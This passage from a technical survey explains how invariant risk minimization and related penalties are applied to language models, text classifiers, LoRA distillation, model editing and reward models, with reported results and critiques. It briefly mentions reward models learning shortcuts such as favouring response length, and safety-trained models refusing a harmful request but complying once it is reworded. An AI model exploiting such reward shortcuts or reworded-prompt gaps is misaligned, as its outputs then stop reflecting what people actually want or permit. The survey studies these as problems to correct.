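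The first condition rules out using the label itself, or any direct cause or effect of it, as Z. It also rules out the example's row number, because a rule based on row numbers could put all the positive examples in one environment. EIIL could do the same, because it has a separate probability for each example.

With suitable variables, ZIN can nearly match the accuracy of IRM trained on the true environments. In a simulation where the spurious correlation changed over time, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its worst-case accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

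Another task was to detect smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. With one recorded attribute, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

The choice of variable also mattered for classifying land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the first condition, because climate itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without either variable, so its assumption probably held on these data.

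### Where the penalty attaches in a language model

Text often comes with a recorded source, such as an encyclopedia, a news site or a forum, and each source can serve as an environment. The input X is then the context, and the target Y is the next or missing token (usually a word or part of a word). The body of the network is the representation, and the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, is the final predictor.

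In IRMv1, the dummy multiplier w multiplies all of these scores. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative at w = 1 for one position in the text is

(average score under the model's own probabilities) − (score of the actual word).

The penalty for one environment is the square of this quantity's average over all positions in that environment's texts. Multiplying the scores by w is the same as dividing the sampling temperature by w, so the penalty tests whether one temperature suits every environment. This is a weak test for a model with tens of thousands of possible outputs, which could pass it while relying on many unstable associations.

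Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, avoid the penalty and adapt IRM Games instead. They give each environment its own last layer and average the layers' scores to make a prediction. The environments take turns to supply a batch, which updates the shared body and only that environment's last layer. Peyrard and colleagues continued the training of two small pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, in three experiments:

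- **Noise.** One environment held clean Wikipedia articles and the other held full web pages with their HTML code. On clean text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts words, where lower is better) was 4.43 for DistilBERT, compared with 4.71 for ordinary training. For RoBERTa, it was 3.66 compared with 3.93.
- **Gender bias.** They swapped the gendered words in one environment. Ordinary training removed the models' preference for one gender only when the two environments were about the same size. The invariant version did as well when the swapped environment was a tenth the size of the other.
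- **New domains.** They trained on 11 of the 20 kinds of text in a collection called the Pile and tested on the other nine. DistilBERT's perplexity on the new kinds fell from 31.5 to 30.3.

The gender experiment gives the clearest evidence of invariance, because the result of ordinary training depends on how much data each environment supplies and the result of invariant training doesn't. The Pile result is harder to interpret, because perplexity improved much more on the training domains, where it fell from 26.0 to 20.3, than on new ones. Dropping unstable associations should make a model fit its training domains less well, so something else probably explains most of that gain. Extra last layers explain part of it, since a model that averaged several last layers but updated all of them with every batch reached 22.3. On new domains, however, that model did worse than ordinary training.

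### The IRMv1 penalty on text classifiers

The penalty is easier to apply when each text has a single label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* trained a linear classifier with IRMv1 on top of a frozen DistilBERT. It used three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots) and tested three ways a shortcut can arise. The label can influence the shortcut (as in Colored MNIST), a hidden cause can influence both, or the selection of examples can link them. The shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed at test.

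IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 points, but its accuracy on data like the training data was 2 to 12 points lower. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between the training environments usually helped, and larger differences tended to help more.

Another experiment used a correlation that occurs in real text, between gender and profession. The task was to tell a typically male profession from a typically female one using short biographies. Gender matched this pattern for 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the pattern was reversed in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is a more useful cue when the biographies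 are alike. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 reached only 47.1%.

These results show that the penalty works on text when someone builds environments that expose the shortcut. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because a linear classifier on frozen features can't memorize its training data as easily as a fully trained network can. The biographies were real, but resampling set the strength of the correlation, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

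### Fine-tuning and model editing

People often adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. IRMv1 can in principle be used with LoRA because its penalty depends only on the output scores, so the narrow matrices can receive the penalty's gradient just as they receive the ordinary loss's gradient.

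Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, cite IRM but do something different. They train a small model on reasoning written by a larger one. The larger model first rewrites each problem in four subject areas (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure, and each area serves as an environment. A training step then has four parts:

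1. Compute the gradient separately for each subject area.
2. Convert it from the two narrow matrices to the full weight matrix, and measure the variance V of each entry across the areas.
3. Multiply each entry of the average gradient by exp(−τV), so that entries on which the areas disagree have less effect.
4. Approximate the result with a low-rank matrix, and use it to update the narrow matrices.

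Cheng and colleagues report that their method reached 79.4% accuracy with LLaMA-2-7B on a reasoning benchmark with unfamiliar problems, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best competing method. Applying the mask directly to the narrow matrices lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. The method doubles training time per epoch and uses about 18% more memory.

IRM requires the final predictor to be optimal in every environment, which is a different condition from agreement between gradients. The mask also depends on the scale of the gradients. With the paper's value of τ = 0.5, it halves an entry only if the variance reaches about 1.4. Gradient entries in large networks are usually far below 1, so without rescaling the mask would change almost nothing.

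*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to IRM. Model editing changes a particular piece of knowledge in a trained model. The change should carry over to related prompts but not to unrelated ones. Su, Wang and colleagues treat varied combinations of image and text as environments and use the total-variation form of the IRM penalty from Lai and Wang. Their objective also includes a term that keeps the answers to unrelated prompts the same and another that aligns the model's internal representations of original and rephrased prompts. Both terms are meant to achieve the same goals as the penalty, so only a comparison without the penalty could show what it contributes.

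### Learning from human preferences

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Both models can learn shortcuts, such as a link between a response's length and its reward.

Invariance methods for the second stage usually compare average rewards, as V-REx compares risks. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) cite IRM in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, but penalize the variance of average returns (total rewards) between two groups of responses. They have no group labels, so they train a classifier to divide the responses to make this variance as large as possible, and train the assistant to reduce it. They also let the assistant differ more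 from its initial version on responses that are unlikely to belong to the high-reward group.

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows how people judged responses from the model trained with this method against those from a model trained by standard reinforcement learning, with a fixed limit on how far it could move from its starting point.

| Task | Win | Tie | Lose |
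|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Helpfulness | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |

The variance penalty seems to matter more than the adjustable limit. With GPT-4 as the judge, the full method won 40.4% of comparisons on harmful requests and lost 25.9%. Without the penalty, it won 31.1% and lost 30.1%. But the inferred groups are easy and hard cases, which don't necessarily differ in any spurious correlation, so the better results may come from focusing more on hard cases.

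Equalizing rewards can also make a model worse where it does well. Suppose its risk is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended ones, and the objective is the average risk plus λ times the variance. A small increase in the lower risk raises the average by half that amount and reduces the variance by a fifth of it. If λ exceeds 2.5, the model can therefore improve the objective by getting worse at multiple choice.

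Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, identify this problem in safety training, where a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when someone rewords it. Their environments are different forms of the same prompt. A program can check multiple-choice answers reliably, but open-ended answers need a less reliable judge. They penalize the squared difference between the open-ended risk and the multiple-choice risk, and treat the multiple-choice risk as a fixed target so that training can't reduce the penalty by making the multiple-choice answers worse. They report improvements of 12.71% in accuracy across groups of related prompts and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar data. The penalty also lowers open-ended rewards that exceed the target, whether the judge scored the answers too high or the answers were really better.

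Researchers outside language modeling also commonly replace the IRM constraint with equal risks. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat views, additions to a cart and purchases as environments for an online shop's recommendations. They state IRM's condition but train with the variance of the losses, which they describe as more stable and efficient than IRMv1. Views are a much noisier sign of what people want than purchases, so the environments differ in difficulty, which V-REx handles poorly.

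IRMv1 would be simple to apply to reward models. The usual loss is −log σ(d), where d is the predicted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, and IRMv1 would multiply d by w. Groups of annotators could serve as environments. But if the groups want different things from a response, IRM would discard the features they disagree about along with any spurious ones.

Recent work on reward models pursues invariance in other ways. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of responses that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. Every version trained with such pairs did better than one trained only on changes in quality. This method needs no environments, but someone must decide which differences are irrelevant. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat text as generated by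 spurious and non-spurious hidden variables, and train the reward model on the non-spurious ones. They prove that, under their assumptions, the non-spurious variables can be identified from the data even when no proxy for the spurious ones is recorded. The guarantee is compatible with the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues only because these assumptions supply the missing information.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests for invariance directly by plotting the average reward for preferred answers to mathematics problems against answer length. The proposed model's average reward varied little across lengths (standard deviation 0.03), while the baseline models gave clearly lower rewards to longer answers. A flat curve is desirable if length is unrelated to quality, but some dependence on length could be legitimate if harder problems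 need longer answers and people judge those answers differently.
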